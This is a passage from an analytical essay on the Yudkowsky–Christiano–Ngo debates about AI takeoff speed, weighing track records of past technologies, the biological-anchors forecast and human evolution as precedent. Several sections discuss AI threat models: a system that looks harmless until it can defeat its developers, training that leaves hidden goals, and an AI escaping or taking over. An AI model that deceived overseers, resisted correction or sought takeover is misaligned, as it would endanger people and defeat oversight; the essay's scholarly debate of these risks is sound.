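On 26 November, Christiano counted EfficientZero in favour of his view because the gain was close to the earlier trend, DeepMind had similar results of its own, and DeepMind had apparently not cared much about the benchmark. He said he would have moved towards Yudkowsky if only one of these had been true. He drew up this list afterwards, although on the first day he had asked about the earlier rate of progress and whether anyone had designed MuZero for so little data. The two points about DeepMind also rest largely on the same paper, so they are not independent. Yudkowsky still broadly agreed and told him, "you win a Bayes point". He added that progress looks unremarkable almost all the time even in a world of sudden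 jumps, so Christiano would gain a little in most weeks and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two.

That is correct as arithmetic, but nobody can calculate the shift unless Yudkowsky says how often he expects the jumps. He explained that his model of AI implied a jump of this kind could happen, and that Christiano's implied it shouldn't. "Could happen" is compatible with 11 percent, which would barely shift the odds in his favor against Christiano's 10 percent, and with 60 percent, which would shift them sixfold. The same ambiguity persists in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, where people still disagree about whether Yudkowsky's side had forecast an AI that improves itself within days or months, or had only declined to rule it out.

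Yudkowsky also told Karnofsky that the size of an improvement was probably not what mattered most. A tenfold gain could start a sudden takeoff, but he thought trouble was much more likely to begin when some step went from practically impossible to possible with a lot of computing power. The innovation responsible might look like a 20 percent improvement when its inventors published it. If so, a chart of benchmark records would show nothing unusual when the innovation appeared.

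## Theoretical models against track records of past technologies

Nobody can forecast a sudden takeoff from a chart of benchmark records if the decisive innovation could look like a 20 percent improvement when it appears. Yudkowsky bases his forecast on a theoretical model, an account of the underlying mechanism that he uses to predict cases unlike any yet seen. People who distrust such models can instead forecast from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to AI to be a guide. Christiano uses both a theory of crowded fields and the record of how most industries have grown.

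### Deep and shallow knowledge

Yudkowsky calls knowledge of the mechanism behind a trend "deep" and knowledge of the trend alone "surface". His example in the 2008 debate with Hanson was Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips. He wouldn't have bet against someone who extended the graph from 2008 to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, because the speed at which chips improve depends on how fast human engineers think. Once AI designs the chips, the cause of the trend has changed, and someone who knows only the trend can't tell when it will stop holding.

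Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. While the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, inflation and unemployment seemed to trade off along a stable curve. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the curve had never been fundamental enough to hold when policy changed.

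Yudkowsky does use track records for some forecasts. He would calculate a moon rocket's path from physics, but he would estimate the length of a familiar kind of project by looking at how long similar ones took, because planners are usually too optimistic. For something truly new, he thinks people can only picture the causes and draw "loose, qualitative conclusions". For example, he might say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that its doubling time will halve.

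A deep theory is most useful for ruling things out. An engineer who knows that energy is conserved can reject any perpetual motion machine without finding the flaw in its design, though the law won't determine which engine she should build. Yudkowsky thinks many proposals for safe AI fail in a similar way. People suggest building an AI that does one thing but not another, without realising that both come from the same underlying ability. He thinks a theory earns this kind of trust if people can derive most of what they already know from a few simple principles, without special additions for awkward cases.

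Yudkowsky holds up Einstein as an example of this kind of reasoning. He says Einstein found general relativity by asking what form a law of physics ought to take, and used the orbit of Mercury only to check the answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that Einstein had spent over a year on the wrong approach, and that his failure to match Mercury's orbit helped him return to the right one. Einstein's principles cut a vast number of possible equations down to a few, but he still needed an observation to choose among them.

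### Ngo's demand for novel predictions

In their second debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what could justify confidence in a theory like expected utility, which says that an agent weighs each possible outcome by how likely the outcome is and how much the agent wants it, and divides its limited resources accordingly. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI able to solve many new problems will, by default, work roughly like this, and he said that his expectation of catastrophe doesn't rest on anything more exotic.

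Ngo asked which successful predictions anyone had made with the theory. He agreed that it fits much of what people already know. But people have often overestimated how strongly the data support an elegant theory, and he thought testing new predictions was about the only reliable protection against this. He expected deep theories to "shed light in all sorts of unexpected places", and found it strange that this one yielded such strong claims about things nobody can yet check but so little about things people can check.

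Yudkowsky answered that the theory does make predictions, but that most of them are already common sense. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex. A sceptic may dismiss this as obvious, but no other theory of the mind specifically implies it. Expected utility similarly predicts that people who want money will look for a way around a rule that stops them making it. He added that natural selection and humans are the only two examples of general optimisation to learn from, and that anyone who forecasts AGI must rely on some theory about them, even if they claim to have none.

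Yudkowsky also asked Ngo for a novel prediction made by the notion of probability. Ngo offered most applications of the central limit theorem, which describes how sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that he could then cite every algorithm that uses expected utility, though this seemed to him too easy a way to win the point. Ngo thought such examples were better than nothing.

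Ngo's argument is stronger. Rival theories of the mind predict about equally well that people want some things more than others, so this observation gives little support to Yudkowsky's theory. He is right that nobody can forecast AGI without a theory, but that is no reason to prefer his. A defender could make a better case from biology. If the theory is right, an organism that appears to waste resources should turn out to be getting something useful for them. Biologists can check this, and if they repeatedly find no benefit, that counts against the theory. This would test the theory, but not its predictions about AI.

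Ngo later explained that he was asking what other people should believe, since they can't inspect Yudkowsky's intuitions. He wasn't asking Yudkowsky to distrust those intuitions himself. Some people see a deep connection between AGI and capitalism, and others between AGI and symbolic logic, so an outsider needs some way to choose between these views.

Yudkowsky claimed less certainty than physics can offer. If the question were one of thermodynamics, he said, he would just tell people that they couldn't build the machine, and there would be no debate. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest with a guess about which way is north. He thought it would be a mistake to walk as confidently as if he had a map, but he saw no point in standing still.

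The theory Yudkowsky used in 2008 does have a track record. He argued then that AI would become vastly more capable by improving itself. Deep learning produced powerful systems without self-improvement, largely because companies used far more computing power. Yudkowsky told Ngo that his argument was correct about its subject, but that other things were also true and happened first. Ngo replied that a forecast also needs the premise that nothing else will make the theory less relevant, and that leaving this premise unstated turns a correct argument about the wrong subject into an incorrect one. Yudkowsky accepted this. The same could happen with expected utility, which might describe very capable agents well even if another kind of AI changes the world before they exist.

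### How often technologies have jumped

The research group AI Impacts investigated how common sudden progress has been. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its staff collected about ninety suggested cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt turns. They then looked for historical data on the more promising cases. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) reports the results, which cover 38 trends in 21 areas.

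AI Impacts measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The rise of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

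Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, a German gun of the First World War | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
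| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

A trend had about one chance in a thousand of such a jump in any year, or about 2 percent over twenty years. The researchers had looked for technologies likely to have jumped, so the rate for ordinary trends is probably lower. But on average, these jumps made up about 14 percent of the progress in the 38 trends. Grace concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that large jumps are more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

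This gives gradualists some support. Grace also found many more jumps per trend in particular features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures (4.6 versus 0.7, counting the smaller and less certain jumps). That fits Christiano's view that jumps happen where few people are competing to improve the thing being measured, although Grace left open whether more effort makes a trend smoother. The *Great Eastern*, for example, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years.

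Grace also found that fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. So a jump may be a sign that more fast progress is coming, which would leave people less time to adjust. None of the trends measures anything like a system's ability to resist correction, which is where Yudkowsky's forecast requires a jump.

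Two of the ten events show what a theory can add to a trend, and how it can mislead. In 1957, physicists developed a theory of superconductivity that won them a Nobel Prize, and people understood it to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found an unfamiliar ceramic material that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later another that did so above 90. Extending the old trend would have worked no better, since at that rate the advance would have come 140 years later.

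An intercontinental missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must gain enough speed early on to coast the rest of the way. Grace calculates that crossing the Atlantic takes about 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any aircraft of the time. A forecaster who combined this theory with the trend in rocket improvement could have correctly predicted that the speed record would jump as soon as rockets had the range. To predict AI takeoff the same way, a forecaster would need to know how capable a system must be to defeat human correction, and nobody knows that.

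### Smooth or sudden, depending on the measure

The atomic bomb can support either side. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the strength of TNT by weight to twice its strength. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. But AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to produce an explosion, let alone suddenly cheaper. One commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* stressed that the necessary progress included producing enough uranium and plutonium, so the physics alone doesn't explain why the bomb arrived so suddenly. Another replied that people were picking the measure and the time window to make the jump disappear. It seems reasonable to pick the measure that matters for the decision at hand. For someone defending a city, that is how much destruction one aircraft can carry, which jumped with the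 atomic bomb.

Whether the first nuclear reactor was a sudden or gradual advance depends on what one compares it with. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that an almost-critical pile had preceded it, but by only an hour. The reactor was a sudden success compared with earlier piles. But it was also an intermediate stage in the history of the atomic bomb, coming more than two years before the first explosion, as a gradualist would expect.

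Yudkowsky also said that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not aircraft that flew 80 percent slower than the Flyer. Measured by whether a machine could fly at all, the change was abrupt. Yet aircraft speed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956. The Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, an average that ocean liners reached around 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Because aircraft lacked the range, sixteen years of improvement in their speed didn't affect the record for the crossing. Although their speed and range had both been improving steadily, the record jumped in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across about four times as fast as the best liner.

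AlphaGo is the case closest to modern AI, and its match results support Yudkowsky's claim that it broke the trend in Go. In a list of research projects quoted in *Discontinuous Progress*, AI Impacts described recent Go programs as a particularly important case to check, using Elo ratings (which score players by their results against one another) adjusted for hardware. However, the study's 38 published trends don't include Go, so it doesn't measure how many years of progress the jump represented or separate the effect of better methods from that of extra computing power.

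The study includes chess, where the rating of the best program rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out. It also includes AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the deep learning boom. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, so a system can matter a great deal without producing a large jump on the obvious measure.

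### The biological-anchors forecast

Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines combined a trend with a theory about brains. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, using several biological comparisons, or "anchors". These included the computation a human brain performs and the computation in all the animal brains of evolutionary history. She then estimated when someone could afford that much, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and more efficient algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10 percent chance of such an AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

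Yudkowsky attacked the method in late 2021, in an imaginary dialogue that starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec estimated from the human retina that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and that AI would reach human level at the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but AI did not reach human level then.

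Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given what they know. Moravec had a good graph only of the first, and ignorance of either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast. Yudkowsky thought Cotra's method gave very little information about the date in either direction. Separately, his own model led him to think her dates were too late.

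Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of the report. Yudkowsky gave the impression that the report assumed present machine learning methods would produce transformative AI, and so tried to pinpoint when it would arrive. Karnofsky saw the report as a way of setting bounds, because if existing methods would be good enough by some date, given enough computing power, a better method could only bring that date forward.

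In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary opponent had already offered this defence, calling the forecast a "soft upper bound". But people who don't know how to build AI efficiently can also need more computation than the biological comparison suggests. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cotra's proposal required about ten trillion times as much computation as earlier forecasts based on a single brain. If the next estimate rises as much, the date is not reliable as an upper bound either.

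Six years after the forecast, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that Cotra had come close on both the growth of spending and the falling price of computation. Her main error was about algorithms. She expected their efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year, but it tripled each year. She had written that she spent the least time on this part and relied mainly on one study of image recognition. Because of this error and some smaller ones in the same direction, she expected the effective computation available for training to grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase, roughly what the forecast required, takes almost 22 years at the rate she expected and less than 12 at the actual rate.

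The error was in the growth of knowledge, one of the factors Yudkowsky had said Moravec couldn't measure. But researchers did measure it, and a later version of the model with the corrected figures gives a date of about 2030. Yudkowsky had also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, but according to Astral Codex Ten, none had by 2026. He was right that the date was too late, while Cotra was right that progress would be smooth and measurable enough to calculate with. Karnofsky's reading of the forecast as a bound has held up better than the median date, because a bound is still useful if events come sooner.

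### The Ponzi scheme

In 2024, Yudkowsky returned to the argument in a parable, *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*. A spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated tells an audience that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144 percent of their money after two years. He says that expecting the same result for new investors is simple empiricism, and tells the audience to ignore elaborate theories about Bankman's motives.

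A character called the Epistemologist replies that past payments and future payments are different facts. To infer future payments from past ones, the spokesperson must assume that whatever caused the payments will continue, which nobody has observed. An honest manager would pay the early investors, but so would a fraudster, using new deposits, to attract more money. If the payments are about equally likely either way, they hardly help to tell the two apart.

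The spokesperson then boasts that his prediction is definite, while the Epistemologist can't say whether the scheme will collapse within two years. The Epistemologist replies that the claim that a coin always lands heads is easier to refute than the claim that it is fair, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true. A third character, the Scientist, suggests extending a pattern only while conditions stay the same. But people need a theory to know which conditions matter. The Epistemologist could equally say that frauds pay out in one stage and take the money in another.

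Yudkowsky accepts that expecting a pattern to continue is the best guess when there is no other information, as with repeated measurements of the mass of an electron. He thinks AI is different because a system too weak to scheme will look harmless, and so will one clever enough to show its developers what they want to see. Good behaviour so far therefore gives little assurance about a system that could defeat its developers if it turned on them.

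The parable shows that extrapolation rests on a theory too, since anyone who argues that AI will stay harmless because it has been harmless so far assumes that the causes of its behaviour won't change. But this doesn't make Yudkowsky's theory of AI right. Readers side with the Epistemologist because they know that Ponzi schemes exist and how they end. He adds that reliable returns of 20 percent a year are extremely hard to earn, which makes fraud the likelier explanation even before anyone considers the payments. He is drawing on a good track record. There is no comparable history of AI systems that behaved well until they were strong enough to take over, so the case for expecting this behaviour needs other support. The Epistemologist says that people must settle such questions by arguing about how the world works.

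It is also unclear how many people make the spokesperson's argument. One reviewer of the essay thought it had been circulating, while another had looked for examples in 2024 and found none. Christiano doesn't make this argument. He proposes a mechanism, in which competition uses up the easy gains, and he doesn't conclude that AI will be safe.

Near the end, the Epistemologist says that relying on a reference class requires that only one choice of class be defensible and that the new case be as similar to the old ones as they are to one another. This year's holiday shopping qualifies, because it differs from last year's no more than last year's did from the year before. AI takeoff fails the first condition, because chess programs, aircraft and the atomic bomb are all defensible comparisons and lead to different predictions. That weakens any attempt to infer a low probability of sudden takeoff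 from the AI Impacts figures. It also prevents Yudkowsky from using the bomb or the Wright Flyer to show that a sudden takeoff is likely. He can still use them to show that an invention's forerunners may have almost none of its effect, because a single example is enough to show that.

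## Human evolution as a disputed precedent

Humans are the only species known to have developed science and technology, and Yudkowsky thinks their evolution is better evidence about AI than any number of examples from technologies like ships and bridges. Later in the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Bensinger found it confusing that anyone gave more than a tiny amount of weight to ten thousand examples of smooth progress in other technologies, compared with how smart humans became and how much they changed the world. Gradualists mostly accept that the human case looks abrupt, but they attribute this to features of evolution that AI development doesn't share.

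### From chimpanzees to nuclear reactors

Yudkowsky starts from the point he had made to Christiano, that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design. Yet human abilities are vastly wider. Evolution selected human ancestors for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting one another, and much the same brains later designed nuclear reactors. None of those ancestors faced problems in metallurgy or nuclear physics, so evolution can't have added these abilities one at a time. Natural selection also works by adding genes, and had time to add only a few. Yudkowsky concludes that a small change to a chimpanzee-like design must have improved something all these abilities share. This is his main evidence for a core of generality.

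He then looked for the intermediate stages that a gradualist would expect. No other primate can drive a car even at ten times the human accident rate, and chimpanzees haven't built a spaceship that gets a tenth of the way to the Moon. *Homo erectus* was a slightly worse human, but it didn't have a slightly smaller civilisation. He concluded, as he had from Amazon and Bitcoin, that an intermediate design needn't have an intermediate impact.

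### More brain or a better brain?

How small the change was depends on what one counts. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If size explains most of the difference in intelligence, human evolution resembles what AI companies do when they train a larger version of an existing model. When Cotra asked about this, Yudkowsky agreed that intelligence would be less frightening if size were the main explanation, but he didn't believe it was. Elephants have much heavier brains than humans, and for large dinosaurs a bigger brain would have been a smaller relative burden. If adding brain tissue were enough, he argued, some such animal should have reached human-level intelligence before humans did.

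Christiano thought the difference between human and chimpanzee brains was mostly size. Brains had been growing unusually fast in both primates and birds long before humans appeared, so he reasoned that whatever made a bigger brain worth having must be older than the split between humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky held a similar view. He thought human ancestors had better mental algorithms than dinosaurs, but he was much less sure that they had better ones than chimpanzees.

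The elephant is also a weaker example than it looks. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Shulman noted that an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but 98 percent of them are in the cerebellum, where they seem to control the trunk. The human cerebral cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's, in half the mass. Primate brains also add less mass for each added neuron than rodent brains do. In rodents, brain mass rises with the number of neurons to the power 1.6, so a brain with ten times the neurons is 40 times as heavy. In primates the power is about 1.1, so the brain is only 13 times as heavy. These differences look like better hardware rather than better software, though Shulman admitted that such explanations still didn't fully satisfy him.

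Cotra objected that if the important innovation came somewhere between dinosaurs and early primates, its counterpart in AI might be the invention of neural networks, decades ago, and developers could reach human level by enlarging what they have. Yudkowsky answered a similar point by saying that the Wright Flyer didn't have to be made of new materials to be the first aircraft that flew. That is true, and it lets him still predict an abrupt outcome. But he can then no longer use the comparison with chimpanzees as evidence that AI still lacks a major idea.

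### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's main reply is that evolution never selected for scientific ability. If that ability is a by-product of something else, it can stay near zero for millions of years and then appear quickly. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every step, funding intermediate designs that people will pay for and dropping the rest. So the pace at which scientific ability appeared in humans is weak evidence of how quickly it will appear in AI.

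Evolution also lacked ordinary competition. In a November 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano granted that humans look rather like a company that won the whole race without a rival, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to his own. But he thought that humans did have competitors, who were "tens of millions of years behind", and guessed that elephants would have become highly intelligent within perhaps 100 million years if no other species had done so first. A lead of that size is modest by evolutionary standards, and it became decisive only because human culture then moved thousands of times faster. Companies also copy rivals' designs and pool their resources, which species cannot do, and Christiano expects large coalitions with a lot of money and hardware to beat small ones.

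Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano gives reasons why AI might develop differently from human intelligence and then treats smooth progress as the natural result, though development could differ in many ways. Yudkowsky argued that because evolution produced humans without selecting for general intelligence, designs that master many fields at once must exist, and AI developers could come across one before less general systems have had time to transform the economy. He conceded that selecting for generality should change the curve somewhat, and said that GPT-3 and MuZero already had a shallow breadth that no animal had at a comparable stage.

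He is right that such designs exist, and Christiano doesn't deny it. They disagree about what developers will find before reaching those designs, which their existence doesn't settle. Christiano also gives a positive reason to expect intermediate stages, since selection for usefulness would tend to produce them. It can do so only if useful intermediate designs exist.

### The cheetah investor

Yudkowsky invented an example to show how even investors who want quick returns might overlook general intelligence. In it, each species has an owner who can copy other species and invest in whatever promises a predictable return. The owner of the cheetahs wants them to run faster, so he spends his money on muscles and tendons, and perhaps looks to falcons for traits to copy. He has no reason to copy humans, who were still slower than cheetahs a thousand years ago. General intelligence produces something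 faster than a cheetah only when there is enough of it to build machines, which happens very late in the process.

Specialised products such as factory robots are the AI equivalent of cheetahs. Companies could invest heavily in them, while a more general system could look like a poor investment until it became dangerous. This is one way the decisive system could come from outside the areas that attract the most investment.

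After the two men had spent some time agreeing on how the analogy mapped onto AI, Christiano said that he cared more about when AI can replace the people who design robots than about when it becomes a better robot. Cheetahs were produced by natural selection rather than by designers, and a half-evolved human could not make natural selection work better. A half-finished AI can help its developers, and Christiano thinks that this alone would make it enormously valuable years before it could take over. Yudkowsky again placed that stage at or after the end of the world.

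The cheetah story shows that investors can misjudge a general ability by testing it on a specialised task. But it can't show how long AI will be useful for research before it becomes dangerous, because nothing in it corresponds to AI research. Christiano also doubted the premise that intelligence brings its benefits late. He thought that a human brain, given some practice at controlling an elephant's body, would beat a real elephant even without tools. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether it was one of the sources of their disagreement.

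### Was it culture?

Ngo told Yudkowsky that he had once found the argument from human evolution fairly convincing, but became less convinced as he learned the details, because a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human jump. He thought humans would have developed more gradually if they had had another intelligent species to learn culture from. AI, he argued, can learn from humans, who will also fill in for whatever it can't yet do.

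Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, took this further in a 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Evolution changes a genome once a generation, while a brain learns throughout its life, and before culture nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Culture let people pass on what they learned and build on it, so human ability grew far faster than human genes changed. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter of a network to reduce its errors. They keep the result, so they aren't discarding a vast amount of learning that a later invention could suddenly save. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect AI to repeat the human jump.

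*We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* disputes how much culture explains. Evolution had already produced mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey acts and when it watches another monkey do the same thing. They make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain. If monkeys have some of the machinery for imitation, why only humans used it to build a civilisation still needs explaining.

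Yudkowsky answered Ngo with a more general argument, that it is a mistake to treat the threshold in human history as a one-off and assume that AI will have a simpler history. He said people imagine a smooth course for AI because they don't yet know the details, and that AI will probably have odd thresholds of its own. He also said AI has an advantage over brains, because developers may be able to keep running more and more of an AI, while nobody can join human brains together or make them a hundred times larger.

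This argument leaves a jump possible but weakens human evolution as a precedent for it. If culture caused the human jump and something else would have to cause the one in AI, human evolution is evidence only that complicated processes sometimes contain thresholds.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* summarises another of Yudkowsky's arguments from biology, which concerns the differences between people. Because all humans have nearly identical hardware, Yudkowsky places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on the scale of intelligence, with the chimpanzee far below. People tend to imagine the village idiot close to the chimpanzee and far from Einstein. In that case, people would have plenty of time to see AI coming as it progressed from the village idiot's level to Einstein's, whereas on Yudkowsky's scale it may pass both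 almost at once.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* points out that arguments from similar brains sometimes also assume that developers need little effort to cross the gap. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects that inference. Two engines built to the same plan can differ greatly in power because one has a worn part, but an engineer who has built a feeble engine from scratch isn't necessarily about to build a good one.

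Christiano used human variation to argue the other way. He estimated that extending the relationship between brain size and intelligence among humans down to a chimpanzee-sized brain gives a difference of about four standard deviations, or an IQ of 40. A simple calculation roughly reproduces this figure. Human brain size has a standard deviation of about 10 percent, so a brain a third of the average size is 11 to 12 standard deviations below average. Shulman put the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4, and multiplying that by the difference in brain size gives about four standard deviations. Christiano thought this was in the same range as the real gap between chimpanzees and humans, allowing for some adaptation to culture, so size might explain most of the gap.

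Yudkowsky thought this "pretty blatantly false". He said that people with an IQ of 40 have mostly suffered some kind of damage and aren't scaled-down versions of healthy humans. The estimate also extends a trend far beyond the brain sizes for which it has been measured, and a correlation of 0.35 means that brain size accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in IQ. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* adds that healthy human brains differ in volume by less than a factor of two. If brains followed the scaling laws of AI models, in which performance improves slowly as size multiplies, such small differences should hardly affect IQ. Something besides size must matter a good deal, though it could be many small things rather than one.

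By 2021, Yudkowsky had slightly widened his estimate of the range of human ability. He told Ngo that DeepMind's Go programs took a couple of years to go from professional level to beating the world's best, even with a method that scaled. He had also read research suggesting that human brains had evolved quickly over the last few thousand years, which would widen the gap between an early farmer and a mathematician such as John von Neumann. He called this "a more gradualist line of thinking".

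### Ice cream and contraception

Yudkowsky and Soares also use evolution to argue about what an AI will want. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, but people don't care above all about spreading theirs. They like ice cream, for example, and use contraception. In their 2025 book, they argue that training an AI to be helpful may likewise leave it with other desires, which become visible only once it has the power to pursue them. This argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability, because an AI that improved slowly could also acquire the wrong goals, although its developers would have longer to notice.

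Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution had much cruder tools than AI developers do. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. This is like choosing the program that will train a network but having no say in the training itself. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network directly. They think human learning is a closer comparison. For example, a child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably come to think so too.

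No defender of the analogy seems to have answered this essay directly, but a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote from the book suggests a partial reply. Many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly in training but behave very differently elsewhere. Gradient descent can change every parameter, but the changes it makes depend on how they affect performance on the training examples. Two networks that behave identically on those examples get the same score, whatever they would do in other situations. So finer control over the parameters doesn't necessarily give finer control over the AI's goals.

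Barnett and his co-authors reply that one could suspect a colleague who brings in home-made cookies of planning to poison the office, but that it would be silly to do so without specific evidence. They are right that a goal can be possible without being likely. But people trust the colleague partly because they know a lot about what other humans want. The child is a similar case, since it learns with a brain that evolution prepared to care about other people's approval. An AI has no such inheritance, although it learns from an enormous amount of human writing.

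The objection does weaken the analogy. If evolution failed to instil its aim because it could shape the brain only through the genome, we can infer little from its failure about a method without that limitation. Yudkowsky discounts the human evidence for the opposite conclusion. He told Christiano that he often has to explain why humans turning out fairly nice doesn't mean that AI will.

### Learning from a single case

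Evolution produced general intelligence without being directed toward it, and the creatures it produced have aims that differ from what it selected for. This shows that both outcomes are possible, but not how often they occur.

Humanity's lack of rivals is especially weak evidence for a sharp threshold. Yudkowsky told Ngo that humanity is "exactly the species that finds it barely possible to do science", because if a less intelligent species could have done it, that species would be having the conversation. By the same reasoning, the first species to develop science will always find itself without rivals, even if others are catching up at a steady pace.

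The human case could still shift the odds between the two views, but only if human evolution was less likely to look abrupt in a world where AI will develop smoothly than in one where it will jump. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of evolution looking abrupt was 90 percent if AI will jump and 10 percent if it won't. The human case then favours a jump by 9 to 1. But if evolution would probably have looked abrupt anyway, because it never selected for science and couldn't copy or pool resources, the second figure might be 60 percent, and the ratio would fall to 1.5 to 1. Yudkowsky could raise it again by showing that half-general minds would have been well worth having for many animals and that evolution still didn't produce them.

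## Predicting where AI ends up without predicting the path

Human evolution may show that a small design change can produce a very general mind, but not how AI developers will build one. Yudkowsky thinks he can forecast the result without knowing the path. In the log that followed Ngo and Yudkowsky's first debate, Christiano described what he expected over the next ten years. Yudkowsky answered that his own more confident statements were about what happens after AI "starts to rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere and the turbulence subsides".

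An endpoint forecast is about where a process finishes, while a trajectory forecast is about the stages on the way. Yudkowsky is more confident about the endpoint of AI development than about its path. He imagined a future that would pass Christiano's doubling test, in which an advanced language model persuades voters and politicians in a few countries to open their borders and allow more housing, world output doubles over four years, and only then does somebody build AGI. He wrote "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES," because he expected this path to reach the same endpoint.

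### Above the turbulence

Four days later, in comments on Ngo and Yudkowsky's debate, Tallinn tried to clarify the metaphor. He described a pit with an edge beyond which an AI is bound to improve itself catastrophically. Yudkowsky thought this was very probably true of any sufficiently capable AI, unless its makers had found a way to keep it correctable. He imagined John von Neumann able to run some of his thoughts at high speed, read his own source code and experiment on copies of himself, and thought such a mind could very likely improve itself to superintelligence. Yudkowsky was sure about minds well above von Neumann's level and less sure about minds further below it, though he thought the edge might lie below human level.

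The two men also distinguished the edge from a "slide", a period in which an AI's abilities grow quickly as developers add computing power or training time. Yudkowsky's model implies that an AI that slides far enough will go over the edge, but gives little information about how fast the slide is or whether the AI is still sliding when it goes over. He sketched a story of how an AI might escape its developers, but warned that the plot "is not robust in the way that the predicted ending is robust". He also suspected that he was biased towards orderly stories, and thought events might start earlier and more chaotically than he could foresee.

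The 2025 book also includes a story about a fictional AI named Sable that takes over the world. In *Resources for Part II*, from the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the story isn't a prediction, because the whole sequence is very unlikely even if each step is plausible. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the route "because many paths lead to the same destination".

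### When only the end is predictable

Their standard example is the chess program Stockfish. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* says that you would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but you can easily predict that it will beat you. Both can be true even though the moves determine the result. If a much stronger player makes a move that surprises you, the player has probably seen something in the position that you missed.

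Quirk quotes simpler examples from the book in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* If you play the lottery, you will almost certainly lose, even though nobody knows which numbers will come up or how you will choose yours. An ice cube dropped into hot water will have melted ten minutes later, even though nobody can work out where each molecule will be.

Forecasts like these are sound if nearly all paths lead to the same outcome, nobody can change that outcome along the way, and there is independent evidence for it. The lottery forecast meets all three conditions because almost every ticket loses, the buyer can't influence the draw, and anyone can calculate the odds. The ice cube forecast also meets them, as long as nobody puts the glass in a freezer.

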